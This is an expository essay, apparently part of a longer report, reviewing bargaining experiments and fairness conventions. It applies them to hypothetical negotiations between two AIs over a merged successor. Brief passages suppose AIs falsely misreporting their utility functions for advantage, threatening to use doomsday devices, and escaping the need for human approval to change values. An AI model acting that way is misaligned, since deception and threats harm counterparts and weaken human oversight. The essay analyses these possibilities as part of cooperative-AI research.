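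Treutlein's objection to this method rests on an example in which two players each choose between two actions. If each does what is best for itself, both get 0. If only player 1 switches, player 1 loses 1 and player 2 gains 3. If only player 2 switches, both lose. The two utility functions already have the same variance across the four outcomes, so a successor that weighted them equally would have only player 1 switch, for a total of 2. Player 1 would be worse off than with no deal, so it would refuse.

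No deal would benefit player 1 in this example, since 0 is the best it can ever get, but rescaling can also fail when both sides could gain. In the square-root example, if A would get 40 units and B 30 without a deal, both would gain from any division that gave A between 40 and 70. Equal weights on the 0-to-1 scales would still leave B with 25, so B would refuse. The two sides could exclude such results by measuring each utility from the fallback, but then the terms would depend on power again.

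Another weakness of variance is that it depends on the list of outcomes. If someone adds a catastrophe that only B cares about, B's utilities become more spread out, the rescaling shrinks them, and B has less influence over every other choice. Treutlein would rather first choose an outcome that both sides prefer to no deal and then find the weights that lead to it.

### Four rules and one set of options

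In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) designed a bargaining problem in which four well-known rules give different outcomes. Players I and II bargain over lottery tickets and get nothing if they fail to agree. Player I can get at most 10 tickets and player II at most 5. Between those extremes, the efficient outcomes lie on a bent line whose corners include the four outcomes in this table.

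| Rule | Player I | Player II | Total | Weight on player I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal increments | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 0.35 to 0.95 |

The equal increments rule picks the best outcome at which both players gain the same amount. The utilitarian rule maximises the total gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get, which here is 68% of 10 and 68% of 5. The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, which is 24.4 at the Nash point, compared with 23.1 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky point and 20.8 at the utilitarian point. Only the equal increments and utilitarian rules need a way to compare one player's tickets with the other's.

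The last column shows the bargaining weight player I's utility would need for a successor to choose each outcome. Equal weights lead to the most lopsided result in the table, 9.9 against 2.1. To give both players the same gain, the successor would have to count player I's utility only about a quarter as much as player II's.

Equality here reduces the total from 12 tickets to 8.2. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* attributes this conflict to limits on side payments. If player I could hand over tickets, the players could choose the largest total and take 6 each, which is better for both than 4.1. AIs that can compensate each other in resources they both value would face less of a conflict than AIs whose goals need entirely different resources.

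The rules also differ enough to cause the kind of deadlock Kokotajlo imagined between two well-meaning AIs. If player I insists on its Nash share of 8.4 and player II on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 3.4, their demands are incompatible and both get nothing.

### What forty rounds did to the rules

Binmore and his co-authors had 16 groups of 12 University of Michigan students play the Nash demand game on this set of options. Partners and roles kept changing, so each student was player I about half the time. In ten practice rounds, computer opponents gradually moved toward one of the four rules to get the students used to it. The students then played forty real rounds with one another for tickets that gave them a chance of winning $10. The computer sometimes accepted demands slightly beyond the boundary, as in Nash's smoothed game.

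Because players could change their demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, the game had 12 equilibria with some chance of a deal, instead of one. They ranged from 6.3 tickets for player I and 3.6 for player II to 9.3 and 2.5. This range included the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes but not the other two outcomes.

Every group began the real rounds close to the rule it had learned in practice, but neither of the rules outside the range lasted. In the five groups that started near equal gains, player I's median demand rose from 4.6–5 tickets to 6.35–7.2. The groups trained on the utilitarian outcome began to move away from it in the first real rounds. The groups trained on the Nash solution hardly moved, and ended with median demands of 8–8.55 for player I.

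The shape of the boundary explains why equal gains didn't last. Each player had 4.1 tickets to lose, but when player I demanded an extra ticket, the two demands went only about a quarter as far past the boundary as when player II did, so player I could ask for more at much less risk. By the last rounds, a player facing the other role's median demand could typically gain only about a third of a penny by changing its own demand.

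This is good evidence that self-interest can wear down a fairness rule, even one that everybody has just learned. Strategic play ruled out two of the conventions, but a group's starting point still influenced which of the rest it settled on. Groups that began near equal gains ended with less for player I than groups that began near the Nash solution, although both had reached equilibria of the same game.

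After the game, the students said what amount they thought would be fair for each role. When one group's median final demand was a ticket higher than another's, its median "fair" amount was also about a ticket higher, though individuals varied much more than the medians did. About 35% of the students said that people should play fair in such a situation, and the rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one had. Binmore and colleagues suggest that people's norms shape what they do, but that over time the norms adapt to whatever behavior is rewarded.

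The design made adaptation easy. The screens showed the last demand of every potential partner, and an indicator showed how many tickets a player could expect from each possible demand. The researchers admit that this may have suggested to the students that they should keep adjusting. Five further groups that started near equal gains played without the indicator and moved at least as far, though they could still see the others' demands. Two AIs that merge once would have no such rounds to adjust in, and each would always bargain from its own position. An AI that had practised on thousands of simulated negotiations would be more like the students.

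### Equal chances or equal money

The researchers supplied the four rules that Binmore's students could choose from. In a series of experiments that began in 1979, Alvin Roth and several colleagues found that people come to an experiment with at least two rules already in mind.

Two people, typing at separate terminals, divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. Since each player would end up with either their prize or nothing, the number of tickets measured that player's utility, whatever their attitude to risk. A larger prize changes only the unit of utility, so Nash's theory predicts 50 tickets each, regardless of what the prizes are and who knows about them.

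In one version, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When neither player knew the other's prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. Roth and Malouf report that when both knew, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other. Equal expected winnings would have required a gap of 50. The first condition had only 8 pairs and the second 11, but later experiments found the same shift. In an earlier study by Nydegger and Owen, ten pairs sat face to face and divided 60 poker chips worth twice as much to one player as to the other. All ten pairs split the money equally, giving 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth less and 20 to the other.

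However, people equalised only some of the things they could count. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a version in which the prizes consisted of chips with a cash value. When players learned how many chips the other's prize contained, but not what the chips were worth, they still divided the lottery tickets equally. Knowing the number of chips allowed them to make the same arguments as knowing the money values would have, but it had no effect. Crawford summarises the results as a shared ranking in which players equalised money if they could, lottery tickets if they didn't know the money values, and chips only as a last resort.

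The ranking presumably comes from life outside the laboratory, where everyone uses money. AIs trained by different developers might not share such a ranking. If one AI takes fairness to mean equal computing power and the other takes it to mean an equal chance of success for each goal, both could sincerely offer an equal split and still make incompatible demands.

Roth and Schoumaker also tested whether experience could establish either rule. They gave one player in each pair a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize. For 15 rounds, players in two of the three conditions unknowingly faced a computer that steered them either toward an equal split of the tickets or toward an 80/20 split favouring the $10 player, which equalised expected money. They then played ten rounds with one another and could see how each new partner had behaved in the last five rounds against the computer.

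| Training | $40 player's tickets | $10 player's tickets | Rounds without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward equal money | 27 | 70 | 9 of 50 |
| None | 43 | 56 | 15 of 50 |
| Toward equal tickets | 50 | 50 | 9 of 50 |

The ticket numbers are averages for rounds that ended in agreement. The two trained groups' results stayed well apart for all ten rounds, with no sign of converging. Both groups also reached agreement more often than the untrained group, but with only ten people in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

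Equal gains soon broke down in the 1993 experiment, but Roth and Schoumaker did not smooth the boundary. Any division that used up all the tickets was therefore an equilibrium, and neither group had an incentive to abandon the rule it had learned. Their players also had ten rounds together, compared with forty in the 1993 experiment. A fairness rule seems to survive when it is one of several stable outcomes and to weaken when one side can profit by gradually asking for more. How long a rule survived in a merger between AIs might therefore depend on whether a slightly higher demand added a small risk of war or made war certain.

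### Picking the rule that pays

When two fairness rules are available, each side usually prefers the one that gives it more. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had two players bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, with a $20 prize for one player and a $5 prize for the other, and varied who knew both prizes. Splitting the tickets equally would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. Equalizing their expected winnings would give each $4, but the $5 player would need 80 of the tickets.

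The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. If so, the agreements moved more than halfway from equal tickets toward equal money; otherwise they stayed close to equal tickets. In one condition, only the $20 player knew both prizes, and the $5 player knew this. The $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger prize, which left equal tickets as the only rule both could apply. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most accepted half the tickets. Crawford notes that people who were simply trying to be fair would not have hidden the information.

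This is evidence that the players chose whichever recognised rule suited them, but it doesn't mean they would use any excuse to ask for more. Roth and Schoumaker note that agreements in these experiments clustered around two divisions, equal tickets and equal money. The players mostly stayed within the range between these two.

AIs could do much the same when they choose what to measure. In the square-root example, A would gain most by arguing for equal weights on rescaled utilities, which give it 75 units, and B by arguing for equal resources, and each could cite a respectable principle. Either could also misreport its utility function, since most of these rules need it as an input. If B's goal is linear but it claims a square-root utility, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it 38 units instead of 50, so B would rather claim, also falsely, that its last few units matter most.

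Rival rules don't always prevent a deal. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on these experiments, gives the share of games in which the $20 and $5 players failed to agree:

| Who knew both prizes | Both were told who knew what | Neither could be sure what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

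In the first column of results from *Nash Bargaining*, failures were only slightly more common with two usable rules (17% of games) than with one (14%). In the second column, the rate rose from 8% with one rule to 26% with two. The highest rate, 33%, occurred when the $5 player could see the case for equal money but couldn't know whether the $20 player could see it too. The failures seem to come less from having two rules than from not knowing which one the other side has in mind. Two AIs that could inspect each other's reasoning would have an advantage here.

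### Agents trained on different standards

Machine-learning researchers have reproduced this kind of failure with artificial agents. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) defined normative disagreement as a dispute over which principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial deals. They represented each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for everyone involved.

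One of their games has two agents repeatedly choosing between two options. If both choose the first, one agent gets 4 points and the other gets 1, and if both choose the second, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The first option has the larger total, but the second is better for the worse-off agent. Tossing a coin between the two gives the agents an average of 3 and 1.5 points, which maximises the product of their payoffs. Three reasonable principles therefore recommend three different choices. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one option and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial principle would recommend the coin.

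The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. One kind of agent cooperated according to a given welfare function and punished partners that didn't. Another kind had no explicit welfare function but took account of how its partner was learning.

In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they had different ones. Agents without an explicit welfare function had settled on different efficient outcomes in different training runs, so they also failed when paired with agents from other runs. In a coin-collecting game, some agents punished a partner's moves as cheating when the partner was only following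 a different impartial standard.

The proposed remedy was a norm-adaptive agent, which has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different function on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed functions. In the simple game, norm-adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. Cooperation improved even when only one of the two agents was norm-adaptive.

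But partners can exploit a flexible agent. Suppose the agent that would get 4 points from the first option accepts either standard, while its partner accepts only the second option. The flexible agent then gets 2 points every time. An agent that expects its partners to be flexible does better with a shorter list of acceptable standards, and if every agent reasons this way, the lists may no longer overlap. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as the most basic limit of their approach. The same pressure drives agents to commit first, except that here they commit to a principle instead of a number.

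These were small programs, each trained on a single game. They knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of standards and the procedure for switching by hand. The experiments show that agents with good intentions can fail in this way, but not how often more capable systems would fail, since those could discuss their principles before acting on them. The researchers suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principle to use.

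### Limiting the damage without agreeing on fairness

If two AIs can't agree on a fair rule, they may still be able to agree on what happens if they fail to reach a deal. One approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, has an agenda devoted to it.

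In one of the group's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. The first demands 50%. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Each could keep its demand but add a clause saying it will try to take over without using the device if the talks fail and the other side has the same clause. This would avoid the worst outcome without requiring either AI to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

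In a less drastic version, the two sides would simulate a war and honour the result, much as Slepnev suggested. Suppose A demands 60 units and B demands 50 in case 1. The simulation would be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, instead of the 48 and 32 they could expect from a real war.

Making conflict less destructive could remove A's reason to compromise. Once A knows that failed talks would leave it with 60 units instead of 48, it has no reason to accept an equal split, or even 58. B might foresee this and refuse to take part. The change is safe for B only if A keeps bargaining as though failure still meant a real war.

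The group distinguishes two versions of that condition. Under participation independence, A makes the same demand as it would if B had refused to take part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, A makes the same demand as it would if it had known from the start that B would refuse. An AI could meet the first condition and violate the second. For example, it might set its demand at 60% because it expects its rival to take part, and keep that demand even if the rival refuses. Had it foreseen the refusal, it would have demanded 50%. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

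Surrogate goals are another kind of safe Pareto improvement. In case 2, B had a device that could destroy half of A's winnings. A could build a successor that also dislikes some harmless event, such as B broadcasting a certain signal, and that gives in to threats of the broadcast exactly as often as it would to threats of using the device. If broadcasting uses slightly fewer of B's resources than destruction, B will threaten to broadcast instead. If B carries out the threat, A's original goal loses nothing. But B still gets whatever concessions it would have gotten by threatening to use the device. Surrogate goals make threats less destructive without reducing what B gains from them, so they don't address the complaint that a merger would reward the ability to do harm.

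AIs could also lose the chance to use these methods. An AI that had irrevocably committed to carrying out its threats could not switch to harmless ones. Developers might accidentally rule out surrogate goals if they prohibited an AI from ever changing its values without human approval, because a war could leave no humans to ask. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models endorse commitments of this kind. In its experience so far, models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a good deal of background material.

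A final difficulty is that the two sides may prefer different improvements. In case 1, for instance, they would have to bargain over the odds of the lottery that replaces the war. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents would still choose an improvement that leaves each at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. With demands of 60 and 50, A would get at least 50 units and B at least 40, as in Armstrong's proposal, so at most 10 units would be at risk instead of the 20 that a war would destroy.

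The existing proof assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that no agent expects rivals who reject the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. Two AIs that could read each other's code might meet the verification requirement, but it is harder to say what they would believe about rivals who reject the arrangement.

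## What people do when bargaining power and the equal split disagree

The people who divided lottery tickets disagreed about what to equalise, but neither had more to fall back on, as A does, because both would have gotten nothing if the talks had failed. The ultimatum game, which is much more common in laboratories, gives the proposer more bargaining power, since the responder can only accept the offer or leave both with nothing. If both players were purely selfish, the proposer would keep almost everything.

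People don't play like this. Isoni and colleagues report in their review that, since the economist Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced the game in 1982, offers have often averaged between 40% and 50% of the sum, and responders have often rejected offers below 20%. The most common offer is often exactly half.

Behaviour in the ultimatum game has several possible causes, so it doesn't establish that fairness beats power. Responders may reject low offers because they dislike having less than the proposer, or because they want to punish an unkind offer. Proposers may feel guilty about keeping more, or may fear rejection. Half is also the most obvious number for both players to expect. All of these reasons favour the same division, so the game can't separate a preference for fairness from the pull of a focal point.

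*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) describes two variations on the ultimatum game that help a little. In 2001 Güth, Huck and Müller let proposers choose between keeping 85% and one other division, in which they kept 45%, 50% or 55%. Proposers chose to keep 85% substantially less often when the alternative was exactly half. A general dislike of inequality would not explain why moving the alternative five percentage points in either direction made them choose 85% more often. In 2003 Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders rejected a demand for 80% much more often if the proposer could have chosen an equal split than if the only alternative was to demand everything, so responders were judging what the proposer had passed up as well as the money.

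Even so, the ultimatum game is a poor model of a merger between unequal AIs. Both players get nothing if there is no deal, so an equal split never leaves either of them worse off than no deal would.

### Fallbacks that people had to earn

Anbarci and Feltovich ran an experiment closer to the two cases of the running example. They had 176 students at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Each student first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to what they would get if bargaining failed. One member of each pair had much shorter strings and so usually earned the stronger fallback. On average, the stronger side's fallback was 43% of the £10 and the weaker side's was 26%. In about a quarter of the pairs, one side had dominant bargaining power, as A does in case 2.

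Some students played the Nash demand game, in which each side names one share. Others had two minutes to exchange as many offers as they liked, but could not send messages. All knew both sides' fallbacks before they began.

If the two sides divide the surplus equally, a side's share should rise by half a unit for each extra unit of its own fallback and fall by half a unit for each extra unit of the other side's. Anbarci and Feltovich added the sizes of these two effects to get a combined response, which should then be 1. For example, if A's fallback rises by 10 units and B's falls by 10, A's share should rise by 10. If people instead split the total equally regardless of the fallbacks, the combined response would be 0.

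| | One demand each | Free offers |
|---|---|---|
| Combined response, neither side dominant | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Combined response, one side dominant | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Equal splits among agreements, neither side dominant | 54% | 42% |
| Equal splits among agreements, one side dominant | 5% | 8% |
| Pairs that agreed | 62% | 80% |

The shift in fallbacks described above would raise A's share by less than 3 units in the demand game without a dominant side, and by almost 7 with free offers. Only the estimate of 0.82 is statistically compatible with a full response, and its 95% confidence interval (0.63 to 1.01) barely includes 1.

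The average shares show the same pattern. An equal division of the surplus would have given the stronger side about 59% of the money. In pairs that agreed, it got 51% in the demand game and 56% with free offers. (About 5% of the money in the demand game's agreements went to nobody, because the two demands added up to less than £10.)

When neither side was dominant, about a third of all pairs split the money equally under each procedure, with pairs that failed to agree included in the total. So exchanging offers doesn't seem to have made people give up on the equal split, but it did help other pairs reach unequal deals, which are harder to reach when each side has to guess what the other will demand.

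This bears on what causes the equal split. Anbarci and Feltovich see no plausible reason why people should dislike inequality more under one procedure than under the other. If they are right, such a dislike can't fully explain the weak response in the demand game. That response falls 0.73 short of the prediction, and free offers remove 0.40 of the shortfall. The obvious explanation for the 0.40 is the risk of making incompatible demands. In case 1, an A that would like to ask for 58 doesn't know whether B will ask for 42 or 50, and asking for 50 is safe either way.

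Dominant bargaining power takes that safe choice away, so it isn't surprising that equal splits became rare. The more interesting result is that the combined response in the demand game also rose from 0.27 to 0.70. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest that once the equal split no longer stands out, people turn to other focal points, such as an equal division of the surplus. (With free offers, the rise from 0.67 to 0.82 could be due to chance. Among pairs that reached agreement, however, it was larger and statistically significant.)

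But a high combined response doesn't prove that the two sides divided the surplus equally. If the stronger side always got exactly its fallback, each extra unit of that fallback would raise its share by one unit, the weaker side's fallback would have no effect, and the combined response would again be 1. In case 2, A would get 74 units under an equal division of the surplus, but only 64 if it got just its fallback. The experiment is good evidence that people in A's position would get more than half, but it doesn't show how much more.

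### Accepting less than the fallback

Anbarci and Feltovich also found a weak response to fallbacks in an earlier study, *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013). They drew the fallbacks at random, always between 5% and 45% of the total, so an equal split always gave each player more than their fallback. The combined response was about 0.4 in the demand game and 0.6 with free offers. It was similarly weak in early and late rounds and when they changed the stakes moderately. They showed that risk aversion could not explain the result, but a simple model in which players care about each other's payoffs could. Their later study suggests that caring about others is at most part of the explanation.

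People may use a fallback a little more when they have to earn it. In the study with earned fallbacks, the response was slightly higher with free offers but lower in the demand game. When Feltovich compared earned and assigned fallbacks directly, earning them increased the response by a small but statistically significant amount.

In 1982, Hoffman and Spitzer gave one person in each pair a fallback of about 80% of the total and the other person almost nothing, which is even more lopsided than case 2. Many pairs still divided the money equally, so the stronger person accepted 50% of the total when he or she could have had about 80% without any agreement. In 1985, they let some people win the stronger position in a game of skill and told them that it was acceptable to use it. Even then, the stronger person got less than the fallback on average.

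A likely reason for this is that nobody was anonymous. The pairs bargained face to face, and those who reached an agreement had to sign a record of it together. Andreoni and Bernheim found in 2009 that people keep more closely to equal division when others can tell that a departure from it was deliberate and not due to luck. In the Aberdeen experiment, where the students bargained anonymously through computers, hardly anyone in a dominant position accepted half. Fear of incompatible demands can't explain the face-to-face result, because the two people could talk and the stronger one could have taken the larger sum without the other's consent.

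How a problem is described could matter as much as who is watching. Anbarci and Feltovich conjecture that if they had paid each person's fallback at the start and asked the pairs to divide what was left, most would have split the remainder equally. The combined response would then have been close to 1, although the possible agreements would have been almost the same. In case 1, A would rather discuss how to divide the 20 units that peace saves, and B would rather discuss how to divide all 100. If both discussions led to equal splits, A would get 8 more units from dividing the 20 than from dividing the 100, and B would get 8 fewer.

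### Choosing a rule before knowing who is stronger

People might accept a rule more readily if they chose it before they knew whom it would favour. In *When Norms are Abandoned*, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) asked 114 students to choose among an equal split, an equal division of the surplus, and a division in proportion to contributions. A computer task then determined who would contribute 400 to 600 yen to a shared pot and who would contribute 100 to 300. The researchers increased the pot to between 1,000 and 2,000 yen. If negotiations failed, each student got back their own contribution.

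Students chose the equal division of the surplus most often (40%), followed by the proportional rule (35%) and the equal split (25%). When two students who had chosen the same rule met, each could follow it or insist on bargaining. Individuals followed their rule 74% of the time, but 48% of these pairs ended up bargaining because it took only one student to insist on it.

The objections came mostly from whichever side the rule hurt.

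| Contribution (yen) | Abandoned the equal split | Abandoned the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 90% |
| 200 | 0% | 66% |
| 300 | 0% | 35% |
| 400 | 7% | 5% |
| 500 | 36% | 0% |
| 600 | 67% | 0% |

These percentages come from few decisions, only 14 about the equal split at the 400-yen level, but the pattern is clear. Half the pot was always worth at least 500 yen, so students who had contributed 500 could not lose by splitting equally, yet more than a third of them refused. This adds to the Aberdeen results, since support for the equal split apparently starts to weaken before the stronger side has anything to lose by it.

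Freer bargaining also made people more likely to abandon their rules. They did so 20% of the time in a demand game without messages, 25% when they could send messages first, and 35% when they could exchange both messages and offers. An equal division of the surplus was most often the rule closest to what people demanded or agreed to, at 46% of demands and 52% of the agreements that pairs reached by exchanging offers. People may have favored this rule less than these figures suggest. It always lay between the other two rules in this experiment, so any compromise between them would tend to end up near it.

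A stronger fallback here also meant a larger contribution to the pot. In the running example, A's fallback is strong because A could win a war, which adds nothing to the 100 units. People might be less willing to reward that kind of strength.

### Arbitrary clues when interests conflict

The equal split is both fair and conspicuous. To study conspicuousness alone, researchers use clues that have nothing to do with fairness.

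In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of people choose between two options, labelled X and Y, without communicating. They earned money only if both chose the same option. When each person would earn $5 from either option, 76% chose X, so two randomly chosen people would match 64% of the time. When one option instead paid the first person $5.10 and the second $5, and the other option reversed those amounts, the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. The people whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than their partners were, so greed doesn't explain the drop. When the larger payment was $6 or $10, most people did choose the option that paid them more, and the matching rate was still only 46% or 47%.

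Taken alone, this would count against the idea that a convention can settle a dispute between AIs, but clues work better when the task looks like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed two players a grid with a base for each player and several discs worth money. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims, and if both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. When one disc was near each base, the layout suggested that each player take the disc nearer their own base.

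With discs worth £6 and £5, about three quarters of players claimed the nearer disc. Players could expect to earn 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when both discs were equally far from the two bases. The figures were 51% and 46% with discs worth £8 and £3, and 37% and 35% with discs worth £10 and £1, where the difference was no longer statistically significant. People will evidently accept a slightly smaller share because of an arbitrary clue, but not a tiny one.

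A later experiment separated the effect of earning less than someone else from the effect of conflict over who gets more. In the "pizza night game", which Isoni and colleagues describe in their review, both ways of coordinating pay the same player the larger amount, so the players have no conflict over who gets more. They coordinated better than when each wanted a different outcome, even if one earned 17 and the other only 4. Conflict was the main obstacle, and hiding the other side's payoffs didn't remove it. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs guide them, although this could not help them coordinate.

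### Equality when the players can talk

Schelling expected arbitrary clues to matter even in open bargaining, because a deadline would turn the final moments into a silent demand game. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) tested this by giving players 90 seconds to make and withdraw claims that both could see. When there were two £5 discs to divide, more than 85% of pairs agreed within ten seconds. In games where an efficient deal had to be unequal, many pairs agreed early, few did for most of the remaining time, and agreements surged in the last ten seconds.

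Most pairs chose the least unequal division that used all the money. In three games, the layout suggested a 7/3 or 8/3 split although a more equal one was available, and none of the 72 pairs that played each game chose the suggested split. Layout had some influence only on who got the larger share when the shares had to be unequal. With discs worth £6 and £5, about two thirds of the pairs that agreed gave each player the nearer disc.

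The players would not give up much money for equality, however. With three £5 discs, the only way to earn equal amounts was to leave one disc, a third of the money, unclaimed. Between 76% and 82% of pairs settled on £10 and £5 instead, and at most 11% chose £5 each. This result should be weighed against the evidence from the ultimatum game.

The same team found a different kind of restraint after slightly changing the rules. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025), players lost any disc they both claimed but kept the others they had claimed. Claiming everything could therefore never reduce a player's earnings, although two players who both did this would earn nothing. Depending on the game, only 35% to 63% of players claimed everything. Of the 100 participants, 41 claimed everything in most of the games,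 while 45 mostly claimed a share from the least unequal efficient division.

When these restrained players had the smaller amount near their base, they claimed the smaller share about two thirds of the time. Envy can't explain this, because a player who expected to get £3 while the other got £8 could have claimed the £8 disc too, destroying the other's earnings at no personal cost. The researchers argue that such players used team reasoning, meaning they asked what would be best for the pair and then did their part.

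### A final offer against a precedent

Some of the arguments about AI bargaining depend on who can make a binding commitment. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, tested how much that power helps when both sides can also make a reasonable case for the split they prefer. Two students played department heads who had to divide a salary budget. In the past, the higher performer had received 75% and the lower performer 25%. A quiz determined which student was the higher performer. That student could appeal to precedent, and the other could appeal to the equal split. Both got nothing if they failed to agree.

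In one version, they exchanged offers and messages for up to ten minutes. In another, the higher performer could end the talks at any time with a final offer that the other had to accept or reject. A third version consisted of only a final offer.

| | Free offers | Free offers, with optional final offer | Final offer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher performer's average share in agreements | 55% | 60% | 64% |
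| Fair share for the higher performer, in that player's view | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Fair share for the higher performer, in the lower performer's view | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 28 |

The ability to commit helped players, but far less than it would have against an opponent who cared only about money and would accept any positive offer. With few exceptions, agreements stayed between the equal split and the 75/25 precedent. The views of a fair share in the table are what each player thought a neutral arbitrator would choose. These views and the opening offers hardly changed with the power to commit.

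The weaker side conceded more when the stronger side could make a final offer. Responding to an opening offer, the lower performers proposed 54% for the higher performer with that threat and 45% without it. Only 3 of the 29 higher performers who could make a final offer did so, so most of its influence came from the lower performers knowing it was possible. Counting failed agreements, the higher performers earned the same on average whether the final offer was optional or compulsory.

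This result doesn't fit a commitment race in which the first side to commit takes nearly everything. A student who demanded 90% could not have appealed to precedent or equality, and could have expected the other student to refuse. The result suggests that conventions limit what a side can credibly demand, and that a commitment can move the agreement within those limits.

### What could carry over to AI systems

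Two AIs could probably exchange offers, and the Aberdeen results suggest that this would make an equal split less likely in case 1. But when neither side was dominant, more than 40% of the agreements that students reached with free offers were still equal splits, so communication alone may not give A its 58 units. In case 2, the human evidence favours the power view much more clearly, at least when the bargainers are anonymous.

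We can probably learn little about machines from the exceptions in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no reason to be embarrassed about taking 64 units in front of its rival. It also would not reject a low offer out of anger, although it might adopt a policy of refusing low offers for strategic reasons.

The danger of making incompatible demands, by contrast, doesn't depend on human feelings. If an AI in A's position expects B to demand half in case 1, it should demand half too, however selfish it is. Team reasoning may also have a counterpart among machines. An AI that expected a similar AI to make the same decision would see that claiming everything would leave both with nothing, even if it didn't care about the other's goal.

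The two causes can't be entirely separated, however. People may expect others to insist on half partly because they know that others dislike unfairness. A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game, for instance, offers a large share because real responders reject small ones. If neither AI disliked unfairness and both knew it, they would lose one common reason to expect an equal split and would need another, such as a record of earlier deals or a rule that both had learned in training.

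Anbarci and Feltovich's students also saw both fallbacks in pounds and pence, so they could easily tell when an equal split would leave one side worse off than its fallback. Two AIs would have to estimate their fallbacks by forecasting a war. In the running example, A's fallback is 48 units if its chance of winning is 0.6, but 52 if the chance is 0.65. If B believes the first figure and A believes the second, B may hold out for an equal split because it thinks A would gain by accepting, while A would rather fight.

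## Whether language models carry human bargaining conventions, and whether reasoning weakens them

Two AIs that don't care about fairness could still expect each other to insist on half if both had learned that rule in training. This is plausible for language models because they learn to predict human writing, in which people often split things evenly and complain when somebody takes more. A model can't predict such writing well without picking up the pattern. Developers also train on much the same text, so models from different companies may treat the same division as the obvious one. Each could then expect the other to ask for half, which is nearly enough to establish a convention.

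The argument is weaker for what models do than for what they know, because after this first stage developers train a model further to be helpful, behave well, and succeed at tasks. This later training differs between companies and may strengthen or remove habits the model learned from human writing.

A model could therefore have learned that people usually split things equally without doing so itself, or it could split things equally only when it gives up nothing by doing so. In case 1, having learned the convention may be enough, provided that each side expects the other to act on it. In case 2, A would have to follow the convention even though this means achieving less of its own goal. Most experiments only test whether models follow the convention in games where an equal split doesn't require them to give up anything they were trained to pursue.

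### Equal shares inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of equal giving inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They had it play the dictator game, in which one player divides 100 units of money with a stranger who has no say. With no instructions about its character, the model gave away 46% on average, while people give about 28%. The model's average rose to 49% when the prompt described it as generous and fell to 22% when the prompt described it as selfish.

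The two prompts differed by one word, so the researchers could compare the model's internal activity under each and identify the features that changed most. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable idea. Some made words like "split" and "equal" more likely, and others promoted "zero" and "minimal". When the researchers ran the generous prompt but gave 328 of the features the values they had under the selfish one, giving fell by about 10 percentage points. Doing the same to 328 other features barely changed giving. A similar single adjustment also changed the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the lowest offer it would accept, but hardly affected its answers to three unrelated number puzzles.

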